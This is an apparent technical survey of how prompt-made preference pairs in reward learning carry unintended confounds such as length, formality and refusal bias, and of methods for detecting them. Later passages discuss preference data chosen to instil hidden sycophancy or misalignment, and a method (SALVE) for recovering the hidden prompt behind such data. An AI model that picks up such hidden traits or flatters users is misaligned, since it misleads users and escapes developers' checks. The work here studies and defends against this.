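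Some of RLCD's prompts also describe people, such as the pair "simulating a wise, ethical person" and "simulating a foolish, unethical person". In a sample that Yang and colleagues published, a user wants to accuse someone falsely of a sexual crime. The chosen answer, from the 30B model under one of the favourable prompts, calls the user "a horrible human being" and then accuses the user of the same crime. The rejected answer offers a plan for spreading the lie, so the label correctly marks the better answer. But a model trained on many pairs like this could learn that being ethical means berating people.

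Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, compared personas with the real people behind them. They turned answers from a 2020 American election survey into descriptions such as "You are a strong Democrat", then asked the simulated respondents to rate both parties from 0 to 100. The gap between respondents' ratings of their own party and the other party was 15 points wider in the simulation than in the survey. Removing the statements about whom the person loved or hated eliminated the extra 15 points, although no version of the persona matched real behaviour on every measure. The researchers suggest that a survey records people's positions but not how much they care about them, while a prompt turns each answer into an instruction that is always active.

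### How much is enough?

A preference label shows that one answer is better than another, but not where to stop. Suppose formality runs from 0 to 10. Bare answers average 3 and styled answers average 5, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For an answer with formality x, the reward that prompt-made labels imply is then

log[p(x)/q(x)] = 2x − 8.

It rises by 2 with every point of formality and never turns down, and a small β moves the model further along this line.

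A reader whose ideal is 4.5 prefers an answer at 5 to one at 3, so the label on a typical pair is correct. This reader also prefers 5 to 9, but the reward ranks 9 higher, so correct labels can still produce the wrong reward.

In psychology, Clyde Coombs's ideal point model describes tastes of this kind. Each person has a preferred level of each feature and likes items less the further they are from it. For example, the reward might be −(x − a)², where x is the item's level of the feature and a is the person's ideal. *As you like it* (2018) points out that too much of a feature can then be as bad as too little. *PAL* (2024) uses the model in reward learning as an alternative to Bradley-Terry's usual single score.

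Prompt-made pairs can limit how much formality the reward favors. If the styled answers vary less in formality than the bare ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5, an extremely formal answer is more likely under the bare prompt than the styled one, and the reward peaks at a formality of about 5.7. But that peak depends on how consistently the model follows the instruction, not on what readers like.

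The evidence suggests that people often want a moderate amount of a trait such as personality or formality. *Vibe Check* (2025) compared assistants with low, medium and high levels of personality on practical tasks, and users preferred the medium one. The low version seemed flat and mechanical, and the high version also had problems. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people set a chatbot's formality themselves and, on average, chose a level between informal and moderately formal. A model trained on responses to the prompt "be formal" would probably be too formal for most of them.

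### One instruction for every query

A reward model could learn that people want a short answer to a trivia question and a long one to a question about a medical diagnosis, but only if the labels differ between the two kinds of query. Labels made with a single styled prompt favor the same style for every query.

In the fairness study, Wang and colleagues tested whether models could tell when it was appropriate to treat groups differently. Each of their eight benchmarks has 1,000 questions where the right answer treats groups differently and 1,000 where it treats them alike. One question describes a shop that bans head coverings and asks which it may forbid a job applicant to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. American law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religious dress, so the answer is the cap. Prompts that encouraged models to notice group differences helped with questions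 like this, but also led models to draw distinctions where they shouldn't. The researchers concluded that no single prompt is likely to enable a model to recognize when different treatment is appropriate.

Style preferences also vary with the situation, which is why *Why Bother Me Again?* allows each user separate settings for work and personal life. A developer could write different instructions for each kind of query, or test in advance which queries a criterion matters for. Both options complicate the method, and someone still has to decide which queries belong together.

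### Whose judgement does the label record?

One pair of RLCD's harmlessness prompts contrasts a "politically correct response" with a "racist, sexist, socially biased response". Many people would object to the second without wanting the first. The label can't reflect that view, because the person who wrote the prompts decided in advance which response would be labeled as preferred.

A vaguer prompt leaves part of the decision to the model. Wang and colleagues note that developers can ask for "unbiased" answers without working out what an unbiased answer would be. The response then depends on the model's definition, which neither the developer nor the users chose.

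One argument for letting the developer decide is that anyone can read and dispute a short prompt, whereas the values in 100,000 votes are hard to inspect. Developers may also have good reasons to overrule what people choose. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue with. They were more likely than people who picked another assistant to say that their choice understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who writes "don't flatter the user" is deliberately going against that majority, which is defensible but doesn't measure what people want.

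### When is length part of helpfulness?

It is easy to call length a confound when the instruction asks for politeness, but harder when it asks for a helpful answer.

Removing length bias from reward models may also remove a real preference for detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers, so the true correlation between length and preference may not be zero. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides quality into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which usually grows with it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) aims only to stop extra words alone from making a reward model prefer an incorrect answer, rather than to make the model indifferent to length. It also found that newer reward models can overcorrect and penalise long answers, so treating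 all length as a confound can also cause problems.

A practical test is whether people would still prefer the response if both answers had the same amount of the feature, or if the difference were reversed. If they would, they like the response for some other reason, and training shouldn't reward the feature. If they wouldn't, they liked the feature itself. If equalising the feature would destroy the quality, as with length and brevity, the feature is part of the quality.

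RLCD's model answered a question about Edison's inventions in 131 words, while its rival answered just "The light bulb". The first 35 words of the longer answer list several inventions, and the other 96 are all about electric light.

If the answer were cut to the 35 words that list inventions and compared with a 131-word essay on the light bulb, most people who asked the question would probably choose the shorter answer, because it lists more inventions. If so, the list and the few words needed to write it are part of what makes the answer helpful. The original answer's other 96 words are mostly a confound, but labeling the whole answer as chosen rewards them too.

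The result depends on who takes the test. For example, the lawyers who compared legal documents mostly chose the weaker document when it was longer.

People may also like a feature that doesn't help them. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. The votes favoured structured formatting (a strength of 0.17) and verbosity (0.16) more than factual correctness (0.11). Formatting is easier to see than facts are to check, so this doesn't prove that voters care more about layout than truth.

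### How often do the labels agree with people?

Yang and colleagues tested their reward models on 2,000 pairs of answers that people had labelled. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Model that made the data | Source of labels | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | Prompts (RLCD) | 52.4% | 64.4% |
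| 7B | AI feedback | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| 30B | Prompts (RLCD) | 55.9% | 66.7% |
| 30B | AI feedback | 45.7% | 66.2% |

RLCD's reward models did better in all four comparisons, though by only half a point on helpfulness at 30B. They were barely better than chance on harmlessness.

AI feedback scored below chance on harmlessness, perhaps because a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" reacts to the word "harmful" and picks the worse one. With worked examples in its prompt, the 30B judge produced a reward model that agreed with people 57.0% of the time, more often than RLCD's did. But the same judge's labels also led to a model with one stock reply, so agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee a good model. Complete agreement isn't a realistic target either, since people and GPT-4 agreed between 59% and 87% of the time when they judged the same answers in this study, depending on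 the comparison.

The figures are also indirect, because they measure how well a reward model carries over to pairs made in another way, not how often people would agree with the labels on RLCD's own pairs. Some of those labels look wrong. In one published sample, a user asks how to vandalise a neighbour's mailbox. The 7B model's chosen answer begins "OK then" and lists some joking steps, while its rejected answer misreads the question as being about email. Neither answer is good, but the chosen one is hardly less harmful than the rejected one.

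A judge could catch errors like this. Yang and colleagues tried this with RLCD-Rescore, a variant that keeps RLCD's pairs but has a judge relabel them. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels.

| Model that made and relabelled the pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| 30B | 54.6% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

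The 7B model was much better at writing contrasting answers than at comparing them. At 30B, the judge's labels were about as good as labels based on the prompts, and better for outlines. Two sizes of one 2023 model don't establish a trend, but today's judges are far more capable than LLaMA-30B. Developers now would probably do better to generate answers with opposed prompts and have a judge label them.

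If the developer asks the judge which answer is more formal, the judge only checks that the instruction worked. Asking which answer this user would prefer lets the judge reject one that is too formal, or formal in the wrong place.

A judge may still share the writer's misunderstandings. Jones and colleagues warn that an AI judge might accept a dishonest article as enthusiastic and so reinforce the error. Judges also follow human taste only loosely on subjective qualities. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), a model rated conversations for empathy, and each extra point between its ratings of two conversations raised the odds that people agreed with its choice by 15%. One extra point would raise agreement from 50% to about 53%.

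### Are human labels any better?

A person who rates an answer may have no settled opinion about it, though critics of prompt-made pairs sometimes write as if human labels were the truth. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which the same person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. One rater saw the greeting "Hello" and a routine friendly reply three times, and gave the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rater saw two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor that differed only in wording, and gave one a harm score of 100 and the other 0.

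Raters sometimes give very different scores to nearly identical items. In PRISM, about 20% of near-identical pairs received scores at least 15 points apart, and in PluriHarms, about 17% of ratings on equivalent prompts differed by more than 30. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish raters who have no opinion from those who form one on the spot, perhaps because the wording draws attention to one consideration. Raters can also be consistent but interpret the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, so human labels can be ambiguous too.

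The inconsistency doesn't simply average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It isn't clear that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the difference in scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model, and they accept that people's preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better.

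A prompt-based label would pass any consistency test because the labeling rule gives the same result every time, but this consistency is not evidence that anybody holds the preference.

Experts don't always prefer the safer answer either. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 votes from more than 736 clinicians on answers to medical questions. In 46.0% of the approximately 5,200 comparisons where clinicians also rated both answers for safety, the answer they preferred was no safer than the other. The preferred answer also tended to be longer. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (a pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551).

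The clinicians' votes matched their safety ratings more closely than the title suggests. Most of the 46.0% were ties in safety, and the preferred answer was less safe in only 4.0% of votes. When the two safety ratings differed, the clinicians chose the safer answer about 93% of the time. The same person gave the vote and the ratings, though, so a general liking for one answer may have influenced both. Elhassan and colleagues count clarity and completeness as surface features, but an incomplete medical answer can be dangerous, so these may be part of an answer's quality rather than confounds.

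The comparison of whole models is more worrying but less reliable, because the models faced different mixes of cases. Clinicians failed the most preferred model on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings and the runner-up in 7.2%.

The fair comparison for a prompt-based label is therefore with the labels a developer could get instead.

| Problem | Label from the prompt | Label from a judge model | Label from people |
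| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning of the quality | Set by the model that writes the answers | Set by the judge | Varies from person to person |
| Too much of it | Still marked as chosen | Judge can reject it | People can reject it |
| Queries where it isn't wanted | Same label as elsewhere | Can differ by query | Can differ by query |
| Whose judgement counts | The prompt writer's | The judge's, and that of whoever wrote its question | The raters', who may not be the users |

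Human votes would add little when a prompt sets a narrow default such as British spelling, because the developer knows what the prompt means and has the authority to choose. But people disagree about what counts as "unbiased" or "harmless", and a label from the prompt leaves out that disagreement, which is what a developer most needs to know about. Human votes record some of it, provided the developer keeps the individual votes and not just the majority.

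## How can unintended differences be detected before training?

The easiest way to look for side effects in a set of preference pairs is to compare the chosen responses with the rejected ones. A short script can count words, list items, hedges and apologies on each side and search for stock refusals. Some refusals don't use stock phrases, so it also helps to have a language model classify a few hundred responses without showing it which were chosen.

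Besides comparing average lengths, a developer should count how often the chosen response in a pair is the shorter one. If the chosen responses are 20 words shorter on average, a few very short ones might account for the whole gap, or nearly every chosen response might be slightly shorter. Length predicts the label across the dataset only in the second case.

Refusals of harmful and harmless requests need to be counted separately. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared 72 system prompts with no prompt at all. Response bias is how readily a model refuses any request, and discriminability is how well its refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, a model might refuse 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones without a styled prompt, but 90% and 11% with it. Discriminability is usually measured as z(harmful)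 − z(harmless), where z converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Here it is about 2.5 in both cases, so the styled prompt makes the model refuse more often but no better at telling the requests apart. A developer who tested only harmful requests would mistake the extra refusals for an improvement.

### What any instruction would have done

Adding a style instruction to a prompt also makes the prompt longer and gives the model another instruction to follow, and either change might affect the response. To measure this effect, a developer can generate a third set of responses with a placebo prompt, which replaces the style instruction with an irrelevant one of the same length. Suppose answers average 200 words with the bare prompt, 150 with an instruction to be formal and 170 with the placebo. Then 30 words of the 50-word drop are unrelated to formality.

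The same split applies to the reward that training extracts from the pairs. If m is the distribution of responses under the placebo, then

log[p(y)/q(y)] = log[p(y)/m(y)] + log[m(y)/q(y)].

The last term is the reward a response gets for looking like it was written to an instruction, whatever the instruction is. It cancels when two opposed instructions have this effect equally, but it doesn't cancel when a bare prompt is compared with a styled one.

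*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a reminder not to see correlations that aren't there with a placebo prompt. The placebo was about as long, but asked only for things like a clear, properly formatted choice. Both prompts changed features inside the model related to structure and instructions. Only the reminder substantially increased the features related to analysis and causal reasoning. So the reminder had its own effect, but some of the changes would have followed from any instruction.

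That placebo wouldn't suit preference pairs, because a request for clear formatting can change an answer's format and length. An instruction about how to write dates would be safer for queries that don't involve dates. Using several placebos would be better still, since any one may have an unexpected effect.

*Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of how small coding models repair their own errors, describes another kind of placebo, which keeps the form of the prompt but attaches the information about an error to the wrong task. This would work for preference pairs if each query has its own instruction, such as a list of requirements written by a developer. Giving each query another query's list would show how much of the effect depends on the requirements themselves.

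### Predicting the label from the confound alone

Another check is to train a classifier to predict which response was chosen using only a suspected confound, such as the two responses' word counts. Accuracy above the 50% expected from random guessing suggests that the confound differs between chosen and rejected responses. A classifier given the full text is less useful because it can also use the intended attribute.

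Even modest classifier accuracy can signal a serious problem. In the earlier example, an instruction to be formal raised the share of short answers from 30% to 50%. A classifier that picks the short answer, and guesses at random when both or neither are short, is right only 60% of the time. But according to the density-ratio formula, training at β = 0.1 would raise the share of short answers to 99.95%.

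Leaving out the ties is more informative. When exactly one answer is short, it is the chosen one in 70% of cases, which gives odds of 2.33 to 1. If length is independent of the other features, 2.33 is the factor by which the instruction multiplied the odds of a short answer, and the formula raises it to the power 1/β. A developer can count these pairs, compute the odds and estimate how far training would push the feature at different values of β.

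Detecting small side effects requires many pairs. If the instruction had raised the share of short answers from 30% to only 32%, the short answer would be the chosen one in 52.3% of the pairs with exactly one short answer. Putting that figure two standard errors above 50% would take more than 4,000 pairs, including those with ties.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the simplest version of this test to three preference datasets, including RLCD's helpfulness pairs, by measuring how often the longer response was preferred. In all three, it was preferred slightly more often than the shorter one.

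Singhal and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit of training they could reproduce by rewarding only length. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the RLCD pairs produced answers that simulated judges preferred to the starting model's 63% of the time. Replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to 120 tokens raised this to 64%. The judges weren't simply choosing longer answers. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 117 tokens but won only 52% of comparisons, while the model trained for length won 64% with answers averaging 98 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged padding and led the model to write more descriptive answers.

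A dataset can also pass the length test and still produce a reward model whose scores rise with length. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset so that the longer response was preferred about as often as the shorter one, then trained new reward models. The table shows the correlation between length and reward.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Before balancing | After balancing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
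| WebGPT | People | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | Votes on a question site | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | Prompts | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Balancing reduced the correlation between the reward model's scores and length on the datasets with human labels and votes, but barely changed it for the prompt-made pairs. One possible reason is that responses to the favourable prompt have other features, such as concrete detail, that are more common in longer answers. The reward model could then be rewarding detail rather than length, and its scores would still correlate with length. The correlation can't show whether this happened. Testing it requires changing an answer's length without changing anything else.

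### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite

If someone asks a model to turn a negative film review into a positive one, the model may also correct the spelling. A reward model will probably score the new version higher, partly because of the corrected spelling.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this by having the model rewrite the text twice. After the model makes the text positive, they ask it to make that version negative again, then compare the two rewrites and leave out the original. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so spelling no longer contributes to the difference.

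Let R(x, y) be the reward for response y to query x, and Re(y, w) a rewrite of y that has the attribute if w = 1 and lacks it if w = 0. For a response that starts without the attribute, the estimated effect is

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

For a response that starts with it, the estimate is

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)).

RATE averages these over the whole dataset. The proof that this gives the right answer describes each response by the attribute W, the features Z that rewriting leaves alone (such as the topic), and the features ξ that rewriting may change (such as spelling). The proof needs two assumptions.

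- The reward is additive, meaning that it is the sum of one part that depends on W and Z and another that depends on ξ. Correct spelling must then be worth the same in a positive review as in a negative one.
- The errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether the model adds the attribute or removes it, the new ξ comes from the same distribution.

Under these assumptions, the part of the reward that depends on ξ has the same average in both rewrites, so it cancels and leaves only the effect of changing W while Z stays fixed.

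Suppose the attribute is whether a text starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the reward. The original contains typos and scores 3, while both rewrites have correct spelling and score 5. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 2, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct value of zero.

The two methods can also differ widely on real text. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o make forum answers longer or shorter and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. A short answer about computer drives scored 0.134, its longer rewrite 0.174, and the shortened version of that rewrite 0.163. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 with a single rewrite and 0.010 with RATE. Across the eight randomly chosen answers from this dataset whose scores they published, the average effect is 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with RATE. Eight answers are too few for a precise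 estimate, but most of the apparent reward for length came from the rewriting.

Another test compared RATE with the naive method, which compares the average reward of long and short responses without rewriting them. The "reward model" was a sentiment classifier, whose scores shouldn't depend on length. The test used about 9,000 film reviews, selected so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100% while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to 0%. If length has no effect of its own, the naive estimate is half the gap in average score between positive and negative reviews when 75% of positive reviews are long, and the whole gap when all of them are. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero at every share.

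The naive method overstated how strongly FsfairX, a real reward model, favours length. A successor built to remove several biases no longer favoured length, but it penalised complexity, which nobody had intended.

The bare and styled responses in a preference pair have the same asymmetry as an original and its rewrite. The styled response reflects both the presence of an instruction and its content. Reber and colleagues criticize Butcher's method on similar grounds, saying there is "no assurance" that the two responses are alike in their other features. Pairs made by minimal revision, where a model edits the rejected response as little as possible, are also asymmetric.

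The asymmetry does more harm in preference pairs than in an evaluation. Suppose a positive tone adds 1 point, correct spelling adds 0.5, and rewriting a text to change its tone also corrects its spelling. With single rewrites, the measured effect of tone is 1.5 when the original is negative and 0.5 when it is positive, so the errors cancel in a dataset with equal numbers of both. In prompt-made pairs, the response written with the added instruction is always on the same side of the comparison, so the instruction's side effects never cancel.

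RATE removes only the side effects that are the same in both directions of rewriting. If the model adds a caveat whenever it lengthens an answer and drops one whenever it shortens an answer, the two rewrites differ in the caveat as well as in length, and RATE's estimate of the effect of length includes the value of the caveat. The side effects that matter most in preference pairs often depend on the direction of the rewrite in this way.

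The method also needs a reward model. A developer who plans to use DPO could train a small one on the pairs and test whether it rewards length, hedging or any other attribute they can name. The test is fairly cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. Someone still has to read a sample of the rewrites for errors. When GPT-4o was used to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced a question about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". It also sometimes answered questions instead of rewriting them.

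### Scoring each pair with two judges

RATE tests what a reward model has learned, but it doesn't identify the pairs responsible. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) describes CAPS, a method for choosing individual pairs. It starts from a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources". A model writes queries for which the criterion might matter, and several models together write 20 responses to each query.

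Two judges then score every response from 1 to 10. One judge sees the criterion and scores how well the response meets it. The other scores overall quality without seeing the criterion. CAPS takes the median of three scores from each judge, then uses the scores in two tests.

The activation test checks whether the criterion matters for a query. It splits the responses into those that score above 7 on the criterion and those that score below 7, then compares the two groups' scores from the blind judge using Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. CAPS keeps the query if d is between 0.5 and 2.0. A lower value suggests that meeting the criterion makes little difference to quality, as with citing sources in a poem. If d is higher, the contrast may be so obvious that the model learns only surface cues.

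The attribution ratio then tests each pair. Let Δ_A be the gap between the two responses on the criterion and Δ_B the gap in overall quality. The ratio is

AR = Δ_A / max(Δ_A, Δ_B),

and CAPS drops pairs below 0.6. Suppose the chosen response leads by 6 points on the criterion and 2 points on overall quality. The ratio is 6/6 = 1, and the pair can stay. If it leads by 2 points on the criterion and 5 on quality, the ratio is 2/5 = 0.4. Most of the difference in quality seems to come from something other than the criterion, so CAPS drops the pair. The chosen response must also score higher with both judges and receive at least 6 for overall quality.

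A developer could use the same method to score pairs made by changing the prompt, with the styled prompt's instruction as the criterion. Requiring a higher score from both judges would also remove pairs in which the model followed the instruction but wrote a worse answer, as often happened when prompts demanded extreme detail in *CantoneseLLM v2*.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on pairs that passed different combinations of these tests. IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions, and PLawBench covers Chinese legal practice.

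| Training pairs | IFBench | PLawBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 25.67 | 41.29 |
| Random pairs from the same responses | 29.67 | 33.39 |
| Selected by the blind judge alone | 31.67 | 42.49 |
| Selected by the criterion judge alone | 31.00 | 44.10 |
| CAPS without either test | 28.67 | 46.21 |
| CAPS with the activation test only | 31.33 | 46.65 |
| CAPS with both tests, but no ranking by the ratio | 33.00 | 46.95 |
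| Full CAPS | 35.00 | 47.89 |

Both scores rise with each added step, but each result comes from a single training run. The IFBench scores all fall on thirds of a point, as they would on a test with 300 questions. On such a test, the full gap between 28.67 and 35.00 is 19 questions, and each step adds only five to eight, so some of these gains may be due to chance. On PLawBench, both tests and the ranking together add only 1.7 points.

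The benchmarks are also an indirect test of whether the answers in each pair differ only on the criterion. A model could get better at following instructions by learning from better answers, even if those answers differed from the rejected ones in several ways.

A confound that neither judge scores has no effect on the ratio. If every chosen response ends with an offer of further help and neither judge scores the offer, the pairs pass and the model learns to make it. In a published medical example, the chosen answer correctly recommends omega-3 fatty acids and the rejected one recommends a drug that can damage muscles. The gaps are 8 and 2, so the ratio is 1. The chosen answer is also more than 50% longer, but the ratio would be the same if the lengths were equal.

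Confounds that raise both judges' scores are just as hard to catch. Suppose the chosen response is only 1 point better on the criterion, but its polished style adds 4 points to each judge's score. Both gaps are then 5, and the ratio is again 1, even though style accounts for most of the difference. This could easily happen in CAPS because both judges are the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with different prompts. Wang and colleagues tried three other models as the blind judge on 50 pairs and got similar rankings, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.84. But they kept DeepSeek as the criterion judge, and different models can favor the same style.

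For the medical data, the method needed about 900,000 responses and 5.4 million judgments to produce around 2,000 pairs, at an estimated cost of $1,600 to $1,900.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

All of these checks require the developer to name the confound or trust a judge to notice it. Both approaches would miss hidden traits like those found in subliminal learning. Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, a method that looks for an unknown trait by searching for the system prompt that would best explain the data.

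Ordinary training lowers the loss by changing a model's weights, whereas SALVE keeps the weights fixed and changes the system prompt. If a model wrote the data under a hidden prompt and the responses are unfiltered samples, that prompt gives the lowest expected loss. There are too many possible prompts to search directly, so SALVE works in three steps.

1. It replaces the system prompt with a "soft prompt", a list of vectors that needn't correspond to real words, and adjusts the vectors to lower the loss. For preference pairs, this is the DPO loss.
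2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes the model put the vectors into words.
3. It builds the text sentence by sentence. In each round, it samples 16 continuations of each of the four best versions so far, tests them as real system prompts on 256 training examples, and keeps the four with the lowest loss.

Hu and colleagues first tried this on number sequences from a model that had been told to love an animal. SALVE returned a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven methods that searched for the text without putting a soft prompt into words never named it. When Hu and colleagues diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE stopped naming the animal at about the point where the data stopped affecting a student model.

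They then ran SALVE three times on each of five models, using the preference pairs that Logit-Linear Selection had picked for sycophancy or misalignment. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 each recovered prompt and had it make five predictions about how training on the pairs would change a model. A separate call to Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether any prediction matched the real trait. They did this ten times per prompt, and the prompt's score was the share of runs with a match.

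For sycophancy, ten of the fifteen prompts scored 0.6 or higher, and the other five scored 0.1 or lower. One successful prompt contained the instruction to "agree with every single thing I say", while a failed one contained an instruction to be mean. Four of the five models produced at least two high-scoring prompts or one that scored 0.9 or more, so a developer should run the search several times. Prompts recovered from random pairs nearly always scored zero. Their highest score for sycophancy was 0.4, from a run that returned an empty prompt, which suggests that the auditor sometimes guesses sycophancy without evidence.

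SALVE is less reliable when the trait doesn't come from a prompt. When Hu and colleagues used activation steering to give the teacher a preference for an animal, only 22 of 108 runs returned a prompt that named the animal. In another 36, such a prompt was among the candidates, but the one returned fitted the data better. They also tested only datasets built to contain a hidden trait. If a dataset has several effects, a single prompt may capture only the strongest.

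When one model makes the pairs under a bare and a styled prompt, the system prompt that best explains them at β = 1 is the styled prompt itself, which accounts for both the intended attribute and the side effects. If "be formal" also makes the model colder, SALVE might return only "be formal", which doesn't reveal the coldness. A different description that fitted the data almost as well, such as "write like a tax office", would be more informative to the developer.

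SALVE is more promising when the responses differ for reasons other than a known prompt, such as when a larger model wrote the chosen ones or a judge with its own preferences selected them. If a developer already suspects a particular trait, it is simpler to describe that trait in a prompt and calculate the pairs' average Logit-Linear Selection score.

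## Which ways of building the pairs isolate the attribute better?

A developer who finds a confound in only a few pairs can discard those pairs, but if it appears in most of them, the developer needs a different way to build the pairs.

### Prompts that differ by one word

Yang and colleagues gave two rules for writing RLCD's opposed prompts. The favourable prompt should be more likely to produce the intended attribute, and the two should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible, to minimise other differences between the responses. For helpfulness, one prompt contains "giving a helpful response" and the other "giving an unhelpful response". Small hints in the prompts had enough effect that Yang and colleagues often found it more worthwhile to keep the wording similar than to strengthen the contrast.

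Opposed prompts also cancel the effect of having an instruction at all. In the placebo example, that effect accounted for 30 of the 50 words that "be formal" removed. Suppose "be casual" gives answers of 190 words, compared with 150 for "be formal" and 170 for the placebo. Both prompts include the 30-word reduction, so it cancels when their answers are compared. But formality shortens answers by 20 words and casualness lengthens them by 20, which leaves a gap of 40 words, twice the gap between formal and placebo answers.

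Similarly worded prompts can also lead a model to make different assumptions. In the survey experiments, "a democracy" and "not a democracy" led readers to picture countries that differed in ten other ways. RLCD's helpfulness prompts are almost identical, but the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on the resulting pairs tended to score longer answers higher.

RLCD also departs from its own rule in conversations with several turns, where Yang and colleagues labelled the assistant's earlier replies with the opposite description to increase the contrast. The favourable prompt therefore describes an assistant that was unhelpful before and will now be helpful. As a result, the chosen response may contradict or apologise for the earlier replies, whether or not they were bad. Yang and colleagues didn't test for this effect, and a developer could avoid it by leaving the earlier replies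 unlabelled.

### Many wordings instead of one

If every pair comes from the same two prompts, every pair has the same side effects. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proved this for pairs in which one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Let p_c be the share of chosen responses with some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, and p_r the share of rejected ones. A classifier that sees only this feature can then predict the label with accuracy

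1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2.

The proof requires only that the two responses come independently from two fixed sources, so it also applies to responses from two fixed prompts. Collecting more pairs doesn't change the result.

The same formula applies within each type of query. Suppose "be formal" shortens answers about code and lengthens advice by the same amount. Length then doesn't predict the label across the whole dataset, but it still does within each type of query. A model can easily tell code from advice, so it can learn both shifts. A developer who checks only the overall average will miss them.

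Curci and colleagues tested how much this matters by rewriting the responses in a preference dataset. A small OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points on four benchmarks when trained on the original responses, which came from many models and were labelled by a judge, but lost an average of 0.1 points when trained on responses from a single pair of models. They also trained a classifier on eleven formatting features of answers to maths problems, such as bold text and hash marks, but not length. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another.

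Drawing the responses from nine models, still without a judge, increased the average gain for three of the four trained models. For Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. These gains were still well below those from the original data.

The equivalent for prompts is to write each instruction in many ways and pick one at random for each query. RLCD did this for harmlessness, with sixteen pairs of phrases, but used a single pair for helpfulness. Varying the wording should average out the side effects of particular phrasings, but it can't remove those that come with the quality itself. If nearly every way of asking for formality also makes the text harder to read, adding more wordings won't fix that. Curci and colleagues accept a similar limit for models, since a larger pool doesn't help if better models generally write longer answers.

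### Editing one response into the other

A developer can also write one response and edit it to make the other. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) call their version of this CLAIR in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. The model in training answers a query, and a stronger model revises the answer. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. The researchers prompt the stronger model to improve the answer "minimally" and copy every part that it doesn't correct.

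They compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 queries. Llama 3 8B was the model in training, and GPT-4-turbo was the reviser and judge. They trained the model on each dataset with DPO and with their own loss, APO-zero. Unlike DPO, which can make both responses less likely, APO-zero treats them separately, with the loss

−σ(r_w) + σ(r_l),

where r_w and r_l are β log(π_θ/π_ref) for the chosen and rejected responses. It pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down.

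The table shows the change in points on MixEval-Hard, a set of 988 difficult questions with known answers. The model was tested after each of 18 passes through the data, and the table gives the best result, with the mean in brackets. The overlap column shows the number of distinct tokens found in both responses, divided by the number found in either.

| Pairs | Overlap | DPO | APO-zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
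| Llama's answer and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it (CLAIR) | 43% | +0.55 (−1.68) | +7.65 (+2.93) |
| Two answers from Llama, labelled by a judge | 39% | +4.00 (+0.56) | +4.65 (+0.02) |
| Two answers from other models, labelled by a judge | 18% | +1.10 (−0.74) | +0.80 (−1.99) |
| Llama's answer and GPT-4-turbo's own answer | 24% | −5.00 (−6.94) | −1.70 (−2.72) |

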